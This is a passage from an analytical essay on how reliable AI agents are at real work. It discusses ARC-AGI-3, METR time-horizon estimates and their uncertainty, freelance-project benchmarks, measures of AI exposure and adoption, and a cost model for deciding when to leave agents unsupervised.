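ARC Prize itself does not regard Astra as generally intelligent. It notes that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike much of the real world. A wrong move in a game has the same effect every time, and the player soon learns whether the level is complete, whereas a refund agent may approve a fraudulent claim and never find out.

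### Can acting make up for fixed weights?

The games reward an agent for trying things out, and some researchers think this is the general answer to distribution shift. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, argue that most earlier methods respond to a shift by adjusting the model, and that some shifts are beyond any such adjustment. They define the reachable set as

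R(Θ) = {x : some weights θ in Θ give an expected loss of at most ε on x},

where Θ contains all the weights that developers could practically reach from the current ones, and ε is the tolerable error. If the correct answer depends on a fact that is in neither the weights nor the data available for updating them, x is outside this set. An agent that can search, use a calculator or ask a person can also handle the inputs those resources cover, so its reachable set is at least as large, and larger if the resources supply something new.

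Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this last step is true by definition. Its practical value depends on whether the agent uses the right resource at the right time. In their scheme, the agent diagnoses how an input differs from its training data, chooses a response, acts, checks the result and tries again if the check fails. Diagnosis is the difficult part because, as Rabanser and colleagues found, agents often predict their own mistakes poorly.

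A changed rule is the hardest case for such an agent, because nothing in a claim about a renumbered flight would lead it to suspect that the rule had changed. A simpler system that looks up the current policy for every claim would handle this case correctly. Wang and colleagues don't count that system as agentic, since it never diagnoses anything or chooses between responses. When a change leaves no trace in the input, checking every time is better than letting an agent decide when to check.

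The argument is stronger for inputs that look unusual. If a customer's itinerary uses an airport code that the agent doesn't recognise, it can search for the code or ask the customer, as a competent clerk would. Either works better than any amount of reasoning from old weights.

### Does it fall behind?

ARC-AGI-3 covers hours of play, while Patel's complaint was about months of work. There is less evidence on learning from one task to the next. *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) let models keep a file of notes between problems. Without the file, GPT-4o solved about 10% of puzzles in the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. With it, the model found and saved a short program that solves the puzzles, and then solved 99%. The improvement lasted even though the weights were fixed, but in this game one program works for every puzzle. Learning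 an editor's taste or an airline's habits with its best customers would take many notes, some of which would conflict.

A system that learns nothing may still take months to fall behind a person who learns. Suppose a new clerk makes ten mistakes per hundred claims in the first month and a fifth fewer each month after that, while the agent always makes four. The clerk becomes more accurate in the sixth month, but the clerk's total mistakes don't fall below the agent's until the twelfth. If policy changes add half a mistake per hundred to the agent's rate each month, the clerk becomes more accurate in the fourth month. An airline whose clerks usually leave within a year might still prefer the agent if its policies are stable.

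Patel's argument also can't explain failures on the first day, when a new employee has no experience of the job either. If an agent does worse than a capable newcomer in the first three hours, it lacks something other than the ability to learn on the job, such as accurate vision or consistency.

The sceptics' strongest case is compatible with every ARC score. The successes came in short, closed tasks with quick feedback, often with harnesses people designed for the purpose. The models' notes left out much of what they had worked out. Developers still spend heavily on training models in advance to use browsers and spreadsheets, which would make little sense if the models could learn these on the job. No result so far shows a model becoming steadily better at one employer's work over several months without an engineer's help.

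The optimists can reply that sceptics would have said the same about unfamiliar games in March 2026, when the best model scored 0.51%. The top score reached 100% less than eight months later, without any breakthrough in updating weights. Agents also have an advantage over employees, because one good note can serve every copy of an agent at once, while a clerk's 500 colleagues would each have to learn what the clerk has learned. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about his own use of AI, saying that once he has worked out how to get it to do something, he doesn't have to work it out again.

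ARC Prize's next test, planned for early 2027, won't decide between them because, according to Faisal, it will be about inventing new ideas. A decisive experiment would give agents and newly hired clerks the same job for six months, with the same documents and feedback from complaints and reversed decisions. The employer would change some rules during that time, and nobody would edit the agents' prompts. Some agents would keep their memory, while others would have it erased every night, to show how much of their performance came from what they had learned. If the agents that kept their memory improved about as fast as the clerks and still handled the old kinds of claim, the sceptics would be wrong about learning on the job. If they did no better than the agents whose memory was erased, Patel's argument would hold, however well the same models played games.

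## How well do test scores predict performance on real work?

Nobody has run that six-month experiment, so an employer who wonders how an agent would do on the job has to start from test scores. Most scores are the percentage of questions a model gets right, which is hard to relate to a day's work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, instead reports a model's time horizon, a measure proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

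### How METR estimates a time horizon

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first pays professionals with about five years of experience to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, it counts as a two-hour task. If METR has no reliable times for a task, it uses an expert's estimate. A model then attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

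The last step is to fit a curve to the results. METR (2026) uses a formula equivalent to

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon for any other success rate p is h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, h was about 12 hours and β about 0.6. Its 80% horizon was therefore 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6) hours, or about 70 minutes.

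A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster. It doesn't cover every job that takes a person 12 hours, because METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified. The people METR times are also new to the tasks, so it compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire. Horizons also vary greatly between kinds of work. In January, METR (2026) put them at about the same length for mathematics as for software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at its screen, partly because models process images poorly. An agent that has to click through an airline's old booking program will probably have a much shorter horizon than the headline figure.

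### The November 2026 update

By the spring of 2026, the best models were nearly too capable for the test to measure. METR (2026) had enlarged it in January, but only 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

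METR has since added longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth in a year. METR's original estimate of the long-run trend was one doubling every six to seven months, or three- to fourfold growth in a year. They also found that public models reach up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

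The models did worse on tasks that need judgment. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Sayash Kapoor, who worked on the Princeton study of agent reliability, said this did not surprise him. An employer who wanted a finished test could not have used any of the designs, but the result doesn't show how close they came, since a design that needed one more day of work counts the same as a worthless one. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

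### How certain are the numbers?

METR treats each task's length as exactly known, although it often rests on one or two people's times, or on a guess. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%.

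The doubling time is stable because an error that affects all tasks equally cancels out. If every task really takes 2.3 times as long as METR thinks, a rise from 1 hour to 27 becomes a rise from 2.3 hours to 62, which is still a factor of 27. An error that grows with the length of the task would not cancel. For example, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its fastest people, and ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data. METR notes that most of its longer tasks have no human completion times, so it may have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

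Some doublings of the time horizon also take more progress than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks that take 30 minutes. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one fairly easily, but going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is much harder. The best models passed the easy stretch before March 2025, so that stretch can't explain the rapid growth since then.

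Other tests give a similar rate of growth but very different horizons. *WeirdML Time Horizons* found that horizons on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, doubled every 4.8 months, but it put Opus 4.6's horizon at 38 hours, about three times METR's figure. A critic on Transformer's website doubts that the similar rates mean much, because many of these tests rely on guessed human times and unrealistic tasks, and AI companies train hard for all of them. The tests could therefore all be wrong in the same way. Even a reliable past trend leaves future growth uncertain. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four models of growth to METR's data, and all four matched the past equally well but gave very different forecasts.

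### From half the time to nearly always

Few employers would give an AI agent work that it fails half the time, so they need to know how much shorter the horizon is at higher success rates. The simplest way to estimate this is to assume that the agent has the same chance of error at every step and can't recover from a mistake. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would then have a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task and a 37% chance of completing a 100-step task.

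For tasks measured in hours, the same assumption means a constant risk of a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of work:

P(success) = (1/2)^(t/h).

A model with a 27-hour horizon would then complete 54-hour tasks a quarter of the time. Its horizon would be 8.7 hours at 80% success and about 23 minutes at 99%.

METR's estimates for real models don't follow this pattern. The table includes GPT-5, for which tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's results.

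| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if the failure rate were constant | 80% horizon from METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 h | 3 h 52 min | about 70 min |

The horizons in the last column are shorter than a constant failure rate predicts, which means that success declines more gradually as tasks get longer. These models fail more often on fairly short tasks, and succeed more often on very long ones, than a constant failure rate with the same 50% horizon would predict.

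One reason is that agents can notice and repair their mistakes. An agent that errs on 1% of its steps, and never corrects itself, completes 100 steps about 37% of the time. If it catches and fixes nine out of ten of those errors, it succeeds about 90% of the time. A programming agent can also run its finished code and fix what breaks. Its success then depends more on whether its checks expose the mistakes than on how many steps it took. But an agent can also miss an early error and build everything else on it.

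Another reason is that tasks of the same length are not equally hard. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been a coin toss, all six attempts at a task would have ended the same way on only about 3% of tasks. Many failures were therefore close to certain before the agent started, rather than the result of a small risk that built up over the hours.

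Some of the difference comes from the curve METR fits. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the curve has to flatten to fit those failures, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% one. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and its 80% horizon rose to over 2 hours. A rough correction for errors in the task lengths gave a 50% horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 16 minutes. With these changes, the 50% horizon is still between four and six times the 80% one, while a constant failure rate implies a ratio of 3.1.

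For Opus 4.6 at 99% success, assuming a constant failure rate gives a horizon of about 10 minutes, while METR's formula gives 20 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. It estimates that measuring them would take about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones, because no model could score 99% if 2% of the tasks were broken. The airline needs nearly every refund to be right, and nobody has measured horizons at that level of reliability.

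### Horizons inside AI companies

AI companies can compare test horizons with the work their own staff give to agents. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A second post in November, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, examined where OpenAI's agents still perform unevenly and estimated how often they finish research tasks without human help. The first two rows of this table show the results, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The other rows come from fitting METR's formula to those results, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths in the two groups.

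| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2- to 4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4- to 8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

The 80% horizons are rough because each curve has only two points. But the 50% horizon lies close to the tasks OpenAI studied. It is a little over two hours, about a twelfth of the 27 hours that the best public models reach on METR's new tasks. The two announcements are compatible, because an agent can complete some tasks that last days when a person directs it and still fail most half-day tasks when it works alone.

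Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the same data to argue that influential forecasts greatly overstate what AI can do. Some of these forecasts extrapolate a METR-style horizon from a model's score on an index of many tests. He calculates that, at 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. For the best models of September 1, the extrapolation gives 26.7 hours, which he puts at 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

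The 12-minute figure is plausible, since the success rates in the table imply about 16 minutes. The extrapolated horizons are less reliable. The 26.7-hour horizon at 80% success is about as long as the best horizon METR measured at 50%. If the best public model's 80% horizon is five to ten times shorter than its 50% horizon, as it was for GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, it is between 2.6 and 5 hours, or 13 to 25 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Naam is right that the gap is large, but his ratios of 33 and 41 partly reflect errors in the extrapolation.

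The figure for Google is harder to judge. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, and says people remain involved even as agents take over parts of it. Both findings fit a short internal horizon, but they would also fit one of several hours.

Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply. The table supports him on this, showing a rise of only three minutes since March. Over the same seven months, however, the implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's rate. The improvement would have been large for a team that can check an agent's work and redo the failures, but barely noticeable for one that needed the agent to succeed four times in five.

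OpenAI's researchers also gave agents increasingly complex work during the year, so the tasks within each group may have become harder, and the true improvement may be larger than the table shows.

### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on work that clients have paid for. Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests for AI, and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety collected projects from freelance websites. The projects cover 23 fields, including architecture, video editing, data analysis and game development. Evaluators compare each agent's product with a professional's and decide whether a client would pay for the agent's version. Human Resources Director's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* (2026) reports that the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to that standard in late 2025 and 4.17% by June 2026.

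The agent that scored 4.17% ran on Opus 4.6, the model with a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks. Both results can be correct because they measure different work. Many of the freelance projects are visual, and such models are known to be weak at vision. A task's length may also affect success less in freelance work than in METR's test. A job's price should roughly reflect the hours it takes, but OpenAI found that price did not predict whether a model could do the jobs in SWE-Lancer, a collection of paid programming work.

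Udari Madhushani Sehwag of Scale AI, who worked on the index, said that agents can complete parts of a project but can't reliably complete all of it. Clients reject work for a single serious fault, such as the wrong dimensions in an otherwise attractive window design. If a project has ten requirements and an agent meets each one 73% of the time, independently, it completes about 4% of such projects. An agent that meets each one 93% of the time completes about half.

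A low score is therefore a poor guide to how soon models will score high. In the same example, the rise from 2.5% to 4.17% corresponds to an improvement from 69% to 73% on each requirement, so models could improve steadily on individual requirements for some time before the score rose much, and then it could rise quickly. Sehwag didn't expect a rapid jump. She may be right, but developers have released several stronger models since June, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 went from under 1% to 100% in less than eight months.

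Without repeated attempts, a result of 4% also doesn't show whether the agents are inconsistent or can't do most of the projects. They already did well at designing logos. Evaluators sometimes preferred the agents' logos to those of human designers, perhaps because a logo has few measurable requirements.

### Why real work is harder

Real work differs from METR's tests in several ways, which could together explain the gap in performance even if no single difference has a large effect. If four differences each halved the time horizon, together they would cut it to one-sixteenth.

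Stricter grading is the easiest cause to isolate, because researchers can grade the same work by both a looser and a stricter standard. METR did something like this and found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Code can pass every test and still be too untidy to use. OpenAI's internal measure counts work as a success only if the agent finished without any human intervention. If a researcher steps in to correct one small choice, a nearly complete success becomes a failure.

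An agent without the context behind a company's software will make mistakes that an insider wouldn't. The newcomers METR times also lack this context, so they work more slowly than insiders. Suppose a job takes an employee two hours and a newcomer eight. A model that can do this job half the time has an eight-hour horizon when measured against the newcomer and a two-hour horizon when measured against the employee. Some of the gap between 27 hours and two may therefore come from comparing the agents with different people.

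Unclear goals probably explain the results on judgment, such as the useless test designs. METR's original study also found that agents did worse on messier tasks. But unclear goals don't explain everything. At OpenAI, agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. That code has a fairly clear goal, which is to give the right output quickly. It also has to fit the company's own systems, which suggests that context matters more there, although the coding tasks may just have been longer.

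The remaining cause is tuning to the test, which can take two forms. In the first, a developer trains a model on the test's own tasks. METR keeps most of its tasks private, so it could check for this by leaving out the public ones. Most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and the drop came almost entirely from a few optimisation problems, a type of task that Opus 4.6 also does well on in other tests.

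A developer might also train a model on very large numbers of tasks similar to those in a test. Private test tasks can't reveal this because they are of the same kind. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can mark the answer, and such tasks are also convenient for tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that recent progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and warned that progress in other work may not have sped up as much. Such training isn't dishonest, and the models really can do the tasks, but it makes METR's tasks more like the training tasks than most office work is. A refund decision doesn't come with a program that can mark it, so the airline's claims are probably among the work for which a 27-hour horizon is least informative.

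## How far does unreliability explain the limited use of AI?

Companies use AI for much less than it seems able to do. An obvious explanation is that models are brittle and inconsistent. An airline that can't tell which claims its AI agent will get wrong has good reason to keep its clerks. But it might also keep them because its booking software is old, its lawyers are cautious, or it hasn't yet reorganised the work.

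### The gap between 94% and 33%

Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), economists at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a widely reported measure of unused capability. *Labor market impacts of AI* compares the work that language models could in theory speed up (theoretical exposure) with the work for which people were using Claude (observed exposure). In computer and mathematical occupations, theoretical exposure was 94% and observed exposure was 33%.

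The theoretical figure is based on *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), which rated the tasks in a large database of US occupations. A task scored 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time a person needs for it, at the same quality. It scored 0.5 if this required extra software built around the model, and 0 otherwise. Massenkoff and McCrory averaged the scores, giving more weight to tasks that take up more of the working day.

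Observed exposure counts the feasible tasks that appeared often enough in work-related use of Claude in August and November 2025. Tasks that Claude did with little human input (automation) get full weight, and tasks that it only helped a person do (assistance) get half weight.

The 94% is therefore not the share of the work that a model can do. If a model halved the time for 94% of the work, people would still have to work 53% of their present hours. Yet the caption of Anthropic's own chart describes it as the share of tasks that models "could theoretically perform", and a Fortune article by Angelo (2026) presented a finding about faster work as one about replacing jobs in its headline, *Anthropic just mapped out which jobs AI could potentially replace*.

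The ratings are also out of date. The raters had in mind GPT-3.5 models with a 2,000-word limit on input and no access to recent facts, so today's models would qualify for more tasks. But the raters knew language models better than they knew the jobs, and Eloundou and colleagues warn that this may have biased the raters' judgment of how reliable a model would be in an unfamiliar occupation. When GPT-4 applied a similar scale, it agreed with the human raters only about two thirds of the time.

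Observed exposure understates how much people use AI. It leaves out other companies' models, so a programmer who works all day with an OpenAI model adds nothing to it. It also gives tasks that Claude assists with half the weight of tasks it automates, so a score of 33% could mean that Claude automates a third of the work or that it helps with two thirds. If Claude helped with every task in these occupations and automated none, the score would be 50%, and there would still be a gap of 44 points.

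Observed exposure also varied widely between jobs. It was highest for computer programmers, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives, the occupation closest to the airline's refund clerks. Another 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, had no observed exposure.

Anthropic (2026) later asked about 9,700 Claude users how much of their work AI could do entirely on its own. Their answers were generally higher than the observed exposure of their occupations and lower than the theoretical exposure. They probably rate AI more highly than most people would, because they used Claude often and about 30% of them had computer or mathematical jobs, which employ 4% of US workers. But they know their own work, and even their estimates were below the theoretical figure. Part of the gap between theoretical and observed exposure may therefore not be unused capability.

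Respondents with at least 15 years of experience put the share about 10 percentage points lower than those in their first year of work did. When asked what AI would never be able to do, people most often mentioned work that requires judgment and awareness of context, which is a complaint about capability rather than reliability.

### When does unattended use pay?

Suppose a task done correctly is worth V to a company, a failure that nobody catches costs L, and the agent succeeds with probability p. Ignoring running costs, leaving the agent alone pays if

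pV − (1 − p)L > 0, which means p > L / (V + L).

If a success is worth $10 and a failure costs $990, the agent has to succeed more than 99% of the time to make more money than it loses. If a failure costs only $10, it only has to succeed more than half the time.

Suppose someone checks every result at a cost of c and catches every failure. A failed attempt then costs only c, so the agent is worth using if pV > c, or p > c/V. With a $2 check, that threshold is 20%. An agent that is wrong more than half the time can therefore be worth using with the check, even though one that is right 98% of the time loses money without it.

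Real reviewers miss things. If a check misses a share m of the failures, the threshold becomes (c + mL) / (V + mL).

| Cost of an uncaught failure | Check | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | None | 50% |
| $990 | None | 99% |
| $990 | $2, catches every failure | 20% |
| $990 | $2, misses one failure in ten | 93% |

A reviewer who misses one failure in ten thus raises the success rate the agent needs most of the way back to what it would need without review. If a check costs more than the $10 the task is worth, using the agent with review loses money however often it succeeds.

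Distribution shift matters here because p is the success rate in use, and the company usually knows only the rate in a test. When a success is worth $10 and a failure costs $990, each percentage point of success is worth $10 per task. An agent that succeeds 99.5% of the time earns an average of $5 per task, and one that succeeds 98.5% of the time loses $5. A shift too small to notice in daily work can therefore turn a profit into a loss. Typing errors alone can lower a model's success rate by more than one point.

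Testing can't easily show that an agent is reliable enough to use. The airline needed 119 test conversations without a failure to show a failure rate below 2.5%, and it would need 299 to show a rate below 1% with the same confidence. A careful manager may therefore leave an agent unused even though it is good enough, because nobody can show that it is.

Still, companies sometimes use unreliable agents. *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a 2026 paper, says that computing makes automation cheaper, while slow feedback and scarce experts make checking more expensive. It predicts that companies under pressure to automate will skip the checks and let hidden risks build up. In that case, unreliability would cause losses that figures on AI use don't show.

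### Assistance and automation

People already use AI at success rates far below 99%. Anthropic (2026) had Claude rate a sample of its own conversations from November 2025. On its chat site, Claude judged itself successful in about 70% of conversations that needed less than a high school education to understand, and in 66% of those at college level. Assistance, in which people refined a piece of work with Claude, learned from it or asked for feedback, made up 52% of all conversations on the site. Automation made up 45%, and was more common when companies' own software sent tasks to Claude.

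Assistance also seems to make longer tasks manageable. When software sent the tasks, Claude succeeded on about 60% of those that would take a person less than an hour and about 45% of those that would take five hours or more. The fitted success rate fell to 50% for tasks of 3.5 hours. On the chat site, success declined much more slowly as tasks got longer, and the fitted rate would reach 50% at about 19 hours if the trend continued that far. Anthropic suggests that conversation breaks a long task into short steps, so the user can correct each one. In terms of the decision rule, the user makes many checks that each take little effort.

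These success rates come from tasks that people chose to give Claude. If people avoid tasks they expect Claude to fail at, the rates are higher than they would be for work in general.

Success rates also change which jobs look most affected. Anthropic estimated the share of a worker's day that Claude could do successfully, accounting for how long each task takes and how often it comes up. Data entry workers scored near the top even though people used Claude for only two of the job's nine tasks, because one of the two, typing in data from documents, fills most of the day and Claude usually does it successfully. Microbiologists scored lower than a count of tasks would suggest, because people used Claude for half of the job's tasks but not for the laboratory work that takes the most time.

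### Why software is different

Programmers can catch failures with unusually little effort. A compiler rejects code that breaks the rules of the language, automatic tests run in minutes, a colleague usually reviews the change, and the team can undo it if it causes trouble. So c is small, and L is often small too.

In such conditions, companies hand over a great deal of work. Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing cited by Infobae in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026). *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. The study found no difference in how often engineers deleted or reversed code written by agents and by people, according to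 a Korean summary, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026). However, engineers could choose when to adopt the agents, so the agents may have had easier work, and code can remain in place for months without being good.

Anthropic is an extreme case because it builds the tools and has strong reasons to use them, but agents are spreading elsewhere. On GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, the proportion of projects that show activity by coding agents more than doubled between late 2025 and mid-2026, according to Anthropic's research on its own coding agent, Claude Code.

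When agents produce this much, time to check their work becomes scarce even if each check is quick. Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week just to read everything their agents write. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of the delays in the company's Claude sessions come from agents waiting for a person.

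Some software work is hard to check. *Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people at 12 companies about how they use AI to develop software. Seven companies used it only as an assistant, four gave agents limited tasks such as code review, and one let several agents divide up a job. At one company, review agents reportedly cut the time to fix a bug from days or weeks to hours. But two participants said that writing complex or specialised code themselves was faster than checking a model's version line by line.

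Another of these companies, which works under safety regulations, built a group of agents to assess the risks of malfunctions but kept them experimental. Those regulations require a tool's weaknesses to be known and documented, and the company couldn't document the behaviour of a system that may answer differently each time. Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues note that tests find particular faults but can't establish that a program does what its buyer wanted. Checks on decisions about what a program should do and how to structure it are weaker still.

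The balance can also change quickly. *The Novelty Bottleneck*, a 2026 paper on how much human effort AI-assisted work takes, discusses a randomised trial in which 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on software they knew well. The paper concludes that explaining the tasks to the AI and checking the results took more effort than the AI saved. METR, which ran the trial, tried to follow it up in 2026, but the new experiment became unreliable because developers refused to work without AI.

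Much other office work has no automatic check like a compiler. Claude can put together an overview of research in minutes, but Anthropic economist Peter McCrory told Axios in *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) that the overview's value depends on how well the user can evaluate it. Someone who lacks the expertise has to pay an expert to check it or leave it unchecked. The airline has a similar problem with difficult refunds.

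AI is used heavily for software work, where mistakes are easy to check. In November 2025, computer and mathematical tasks made up 34% of conversations on Claude's chat site and 46% of the traffic from companies' software, though these occupations account for only 4% of US jobs. Easy checking may be one reason, but programmers also tend to try new software early, and developers can train models especially well on work that a program can mark. Models are therefore most capable in the same field where their failures do the least damage, and usage figures can't separate the effects of these two advantages.

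### Law, cost, organisation and habit

Some of what AI can do goes unused for reasons that have little to do with how well models work. Eloundou and colleagues rated authorising drug refills as a task that a language model could speed up by itself, but Massenkoff and McCrory never saw Claude do it. A more reliable model would not change who may legally authorise a prescription. Massenkoff and McCrory list legal limits, software requirements and human verification steps, along with the limitations of models, as possible reasons why such tasks don't appear in actual use.

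Cost can matter more than any of these. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform three quarters of physical tasks in the US, mostly in limited settings, but are cheap enough to compete with people for only 0.3% of all job tasks. Price is a smaller obstacle for language models, which often cost far less than the person who checks their output.

Many people see unused capability mainly as a failure of adoption. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, uses the term "capability overhang" to mean that models can already do more than people use them for. In Microsoft's *Five ways we’re confusing AI capability and AI reality*, he blames old systems, governance, the work of connecting software and slow organisational change, and says that larger models won't solve these problems. In Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that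 use Claude said the most valuable uses often required them to reorganise jobs and workplaces.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect slow adoption, but they don't regard it simply as a failure. In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), they compare AI with electricity and argue that its effects will spread over decades, because people and institutions change more slowly than inventions. They think caution is reasonable where mistakes are dangerous, and the Princeton results on agents' reliability support this view. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, part of Scott's overhang is not yet usable, and a company would be mistaken to reorganise itself around it.

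The best evidence that organisation and habit limit the use of AI comes from cases where people use the same model differently. The median conversation that produces a blog post takes 13 rounds of exchange in Claude's chat or office products, but a single prompt in Claude Code. Anthropic rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average, and still 0.26 points higher when both products ran on Sonnet models. Habit and product design probably explain some of this difference, though the people who choose Claude Code may also be better at judging when to trust a model.

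Anthropic's employees also get more out of AI than other people do. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked how much time AI saves on tasks that suit it. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% said such a task takes a quarter of the usual time or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic's staff know the tools well and work at a company built around them. But many of them also write software, where mistakes are easier to catch, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from skill or organisation.

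Most of these figures come from companies that sell AI, which would rather blame customers for adopting it slowly than admit that their products are unreliable. Bohnsack makes a similar complaint in *The Quiet Displacement* about an Anthropic report that was meant to examine whether AI was reducing employment, but much of which was about why organisations weren't using AI more. Still, Anthropic also published the success rates of 66 to 70%, which don't make its product look good.

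### Can one put a number on unreliability?

The limited use of AI can't be divided among its causes in shares that add up to 100%, because the causes multiply each other's effects. Suppose an agent succeeds 95% of the time, a success is worth $10, and a failure costs $990, of which $900 is legal liability. The company doesn't use the agent because it would need a success rate above 99%. It would use the agent if the success rate rose to 99.5%, or if the liability were removed, which would lower the threshold to 90%. Since either change would be enough, unreliability and liability each explain all of the non-use.

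Other causes overlap in the same way. Participants in Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues' interviews said that agents often lacked information that was scattered across departments or not allowed to leave the premises. An agent that gives wrong answers for this reason looks unreliable, although better access to the company's files might fix the errors. Surveys can't separate these causes either. *Position: Avoid Overstretching LLMs for every Enterprise Task* (a 2026 paper) cites a survey in which leaders in software quality named privacy risks (67%), difficult integration (64%) and hallucination or unreliability (60%) as barriers. These answers add up to 191% because leaders could name more than one barrier, so the 60% doesn't measure how much of the limited use is due to unreliability.

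Anthropic's January 2026 report on the November conversations first estimated that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth over the next decade. The estimate fell to about 1.0 point after accounting for how often Claude failed. On these figures, unreliability removes about 44% of the potential gain.

That share could be too low, because adjusting for success rates counts a failed task only as time not saved, while an uncaught failure can do damage. The adjustment also misses tasks that people never try because they expect AI to fail. But the share could be too high for today's models, since the conversations predate even Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude judged its own success. It is also a share of the benefit from using AI, and nobody can convert it into a share of the 61-point gap between theoretical and observed exposure, some of which comes from how Massenkoff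 and McCrory built the two measures.

The decision rule gives a clearer answer for particular kinds of work. Unreliability, or the lack of proof that an agent is reliable, is reason enough to keep people in charge when a single failure would do serious damage and checking the work takes nearly as much effort as doing it. That would be true even if every legal and technical obstacle disappeared. But unreliability can't be the main obstacle when a person can check a draft in seconds, because millions of people already find AI worth using when it fails about a third of the time. If a company's staff don't use AI even for such drafts, the more likely reasons are the company's rules, software or habits.

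## How can brittleness be reduced, detected or contained?

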